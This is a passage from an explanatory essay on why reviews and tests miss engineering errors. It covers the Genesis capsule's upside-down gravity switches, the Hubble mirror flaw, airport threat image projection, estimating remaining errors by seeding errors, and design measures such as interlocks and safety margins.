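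NASA's *Genesis Mishap Investigation Board Report* traces the crash to the capsule's gravity switches. Each switch held a small mass on a spring. As the air slowed the capsule, the mass should have compressed the spring and closed a circuit, which would have started the timer for the parachutes. But the design had the switches upside down, so the masses could not compress the springs. The capsule carried two electronic control units in case one failed, and both had the same mistake.

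Much of the Genesis design came from Stardust, another sample-return mission. The engineers needed functions that the Stardust electronics lacked, and during the redesign they moved the switches from one circuit card to another, according to a later NASA summary. They also copied a Stardust requirement that the switches respond to a "descending X axial deceleration", without a diagram showing which way X pointed.

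Several checks failed to catch the error:

| Check | Why it missed the upside-down switches |
|---|---|
| Design review of the control unit | It lasted four hours and covered 148 pages of charts with little technical content |
| Electrical test of the unit | It showed that the circuit was continuous, not which way the switches faced |
| Comparison with the Stardust drawings | An electrical engineer did it without enough experience of complex mechanical drawings |
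| Cross-check of the parachute analysis | Two engineers read the analysis but did not notice that it contained no actual verification |
| "Red Team" of extra reviewers | It had three days in June 2000, and nobody completed a follow-up action from October |

The engineers had planned to test the switches in a centrifuge, which spins equipment to imitate strong acceleration, but they compared drawings instead. The only notice managers received was the line "moved to unit test; separate test not required" in two presentations. Nobody could remember discussing the line, and managers assumed that the unit test would also check which way the switches faced.

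A centrifuge test would have been better than another review because it would have required less interpretation. A reviewer had to work out from the drawings how the switch operated, how it sat in the capsule and which way the capsule would decelerate, and a mistake about any of these could hide the error. In a centrifuge, the circuit either closes or stays open. But the engineers would still have had to mount the unit the right way round, so a misunderstanding about direction could have spoiled this test too. That is why NASA engineers say "test as you fly", meaning that a test should reproduce the conditions of the real mission. The electrical test was carried out properly, but it did not check whether deceleration would close the switch.

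NASA's investigators wanted more effective reviews rather than a greater number of them. They accepted that comparing drawings can be an adequate substitute for a physical test in some cases, but said that several qualified engineers should ideally have made the comparison independently and then checked their results against each other, which is close to a blind check.

Genesis had little money to spare for testing. The mission had a fixed cost limit, and NASA could cancel it for going over. Its budget reserve was 11% when NASA confirmed the project and 7.2% by the critical design review. Many people involved also believed that a design inherited from an earlier mission needed less scrutiny. Stardust had passed a centrifuge test, but its switches faced the right way, so that test couldn't show how Genesis's altered design would behave.

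### Hubble: the warnings that nobody believed

A different instrument helps only if people take its results seriously. NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in April 1990 and found within two months that it could not focus properly. According to NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), the manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, had polished the 2.4-metre main mirror into the wrong shape.

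While polishing the mirror, technicians measured it with a reflective null corrector, an optical device containing two small mirrors and a lens. The lens was 1.3 millimetres out of position, so they carefully polished the mirror to the wrong shape. Perkin-Elmer never remeasured the spacing after assembling the device.

Two other instruments indicated the problem before launch. One was a second corrector made only of lenses. The other imitated the reflection from a perfect mirror, and so tested the main device directly. Perkin-Elmer's staff trusted the main device and blamed the discrepancies on the other two instruments, which they regarded as "uncertified". Nobody had defined the term, and investigators found no record that anyone had certified the main device either.

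Staff reasoned that only the main device could reach the required precision of 0.01 of a wavelength of light. NASA's investigators later put the accuracy of the lens-only corrector at 0.02 wavelengths and that of the other instrument at 0.14. The mirror's error was about 0.4 wavelengths, 20 times the corrector's uncertainty and nearly three times the other instrument's. Both were therefore accurate enough to reveal the error, though not to certify the finished mirror.

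One way to prevent this mistake is to agree before the second measurement how large a difference people may ignore, and to require an explanation for anything larger. For instruments accurate to 0.01 and 0.02 wavelengths, a difference of a few hundredths could be ignored, but 0.4 would need an explanation. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result. It also takes time to investigate discrepancies that turn out to be harmless, and Perkin-Elmer was already short of time and money.

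Hubble's managers had other chances to use a second method. Eastman Kodak had made a backup mirror with quite different techniques, and either that mirror or Kodak's instruments could have provided a cross-check. Late in the project, an advisory group recommended simple tests for a large error. Project managers did not seriously consider them, mainly because they could not imagine such an error, though cost and schedule also mattered.

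### Show checkers what they missed

In one of the Berlin experiments on shared monitoring, individual feedback was enough to remove the loss of effort. To give this feedback, an organisation has to record each person's findings separately before pooling them, so that one person's work doesn't conceal what another missed. Ordinary work rarely reveals what a checker missed, so feedback usually depends on deliberately planted errors.

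Airports do this on a large scale with threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses a button to report the weapon, the machine reveals that it was not real, and the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image. Airports typically do this with 1–4% of bags. In the European Union, screeners who score too low must have extra training.

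In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million such images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They found that about 100 images per person gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that about 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. This held only if the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. The scores also predicted how screeners did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past them. Another team had earlier found a modest correlation between the two measures in one set of data and none in another.

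At this airport, where fictional threats appeared in 2.9% of bags, a screener would have to examine about 3,400 bags to see 100 of them. A score based on 100 images would still be too unreliable for decisions about a screener's career. Psychologists recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally 0.9, for decisions with consequences for an individual. Based on the standard formula, which fitted the airport's data, a screener would need to see about 170 images to reach 0.8 and nearly 390 to reach 0.9. A firm that checks a few bridges a year could never collect that many results for one engineer, though it might learn something by pooling results across a department.

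### Seeding also changes what people look for

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so adding fake ones may help them find real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with students who searched for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment with 81 students, adding targets raised the share of ordinary targets they found from 68.7% to 74.4%.

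The benefit was mostly limited to the kind of target the researchers had added. Four-fifths of the extra targets were one letter, and students' success with that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Their success with the other letter rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been chance. In an earlier experiment, students got no better at finding a letter that never appeared among the extra targets. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes that resembled the target they had seen most often, which may explain why the benefit was limited.

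If this carries over to engineering, reviewers who regularly find seeded arithmetic errors may get better at catching such errors without becoming any more likely to notice a missing load. But searching for letters is very different from reviewing a bridge, and Becker and colleagues think the benefit might spread further when people search for broad categories, such as weapons.

The same experiment provides only weak evidence that feedback helps. Students who were told whether they had found each extra target scored 75.1% overall, compared with 68.0% for students who were not told. But the improvement from adding targets did not differ reliably between the groups, so the students who received feedback may already have been better at the task.

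### Estimating what remains

An organisation can also use seeded errors to estimate how many real ones are left. Suppose it hides 20 errors in a design, and reviewers find 16 of them (80%) along with 40 real errors. If they also found 80% of the real errors, the design originally had 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50, and about ten remain.

The estimate holds only if the real errors are no harder to find than the seeded ones. The next table shows what happens if they are harder.

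| Share of real errors found | Real errors at the start | Still undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, as for seeded errors | 50 | 10 |
| 60% | 67 | 27 |
| 40% | 100 | 60 |
| 20% | 200 | 160 |

Real errors are probably harder to find than planted ones, because people can plant only the kinds of error they can think of. Nobody at Davis-Besse would have planted the false belief about boric acid as a test error, because everyone who might have done so shared that belief.

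Earlier checks also remove the easy errors first. In the invented example with 1,000 errors, the first checker leaves 100, most of them hard. If the organisation then plants new errors with the original mix of easy and hard ones, the second checker will find 90% of these but only about 32 of the 100 real errors. The calculation then gives about four remaining real errors, when the true number is about 68.

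Seeded errors can also look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images from a European airport. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic in some way. Some weapons appeared to pass through another object, and others lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of images of bags. A screener who learns to spot these flaws will score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

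Even if the seeded errors are perfectly realistic, using only 20 leaves a lot of uncertainty. If reviewers find 16, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, so between two and 31 real errors could remain beyond the 40 they found. An organisation can reduce this uncertainty by planting more errors, and can make them more realistic by copying mistakes that earlier reviews missed and later tests exposed. It must also remove every seeded error afterwards, because any left in the design could cause an accident. This is easiest if reviewers work on a copy.

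### Put the review's limits and powers in writing

A reviewer can miss an error because nobody asked them to check that part of the work, or find one and be unable to act on it. A written agreement can address both problems by listing what the reviewer must calculate or test, the time and money available, and who has to resolve each concern. The final certificate should list what the reviewer did not check. At the Florida bridge, such a list would have shown everyone that the joints still needed checking.

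Genesis shows why each responsibility should be assigned to a named person. The chief systems engineer, who held three jobs on the project, believed he was responsible for the gravity switches, but the engineers working on related parts each thought the switches were someone else's responsibility. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission for NASA, the lead systems engineer had agreed not to cross-check the work of the capsule's builder, Lockheed Martin. NASA recommended that projects consider making one engineer responsible for everything that has to work during one phase of a mission, such as landing.

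It also recommended a permanent review team over a Red Team brought in late in a project, because newcomers need time to understand the design. But a permanent team may come to share the designers' assumptions. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the permanent team but ask an outsider to recalculate a few critical results.

Authority to stop work is useful only if someone who understands the evidence has it. For Hubble, NASA concluded that quality-assurance staff should have clear authority to stop work and a way to report to top management without going through the project. At Perkin-Elmer, these staff reported through the project's own managers, and nobody told them that colleagues were assembling the null corrector behind a locked door. But they were not optical specialists, so they could not have recognised a suspicious result by themselves. The people who could were in the division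 that made the mirror. Some were deeply worried by the conflicting measurements, but there is no sign that they formally raised the matter outside the division.

These recommendations rest on investigators' judgement after failures, not on trials. They also have drawbacks, because people will sometimes stop work for a false alarm, and a detailed list of what to check may discourage reviewers from looking at anything else.

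### Needing fewer catches

Organisations can also make errors less dangerous, so that safety does not depend on someone noticing them. An interlock prevents an action unless conditions are safe. For example, a microwave oven will not run with its door open. At Three Mile Island, an interlock could have kept the reactor from running with the valves on both emergency water lines closed. Instead, the plant relied on people to follow a rule in its licence. An interlock works even when people are bored, but it can break, block an action that people need in an emergency, or annoy them so much that they disconnect it.

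A safety margin makes something stronger than it needs to be. A support with 1.5 times the required strength will still hold if the real load is up to 1.5 times what the engineer assumed. Margins can absorb modest errors of any kind, including ones nobody has imagined. But they add weight and cost, and they cannot cover every large error, such as the one at Diablo Canyon, where the air conditioners weighed more than three times what the designers had assumed.

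Designers can also limit the effects of a fault, as Boeing did when it redesigned MCAS, or make the system repairable. NASA designed Hubble so that astronauts could replace its instruments, and in 1993 they installed optics that corrected its blurred images.

Genesis contained an error that its design could tolerate. After the crash, NASA's investigators found that one of the two control units lacked a resistor in the circuit that timed the release of the first parachute. A technician had probably removed it by accident while changing parts a tenth of an inch away. Inspectors did not notice, and the unit passed all its tests because the incomplete circuit happened to behave correctly each time. It might have failed in flight, but the second unit had all its resistors and could have released the parachute alone. The switches, however, were upside down in both units, so the second unit could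 not make up for that error.
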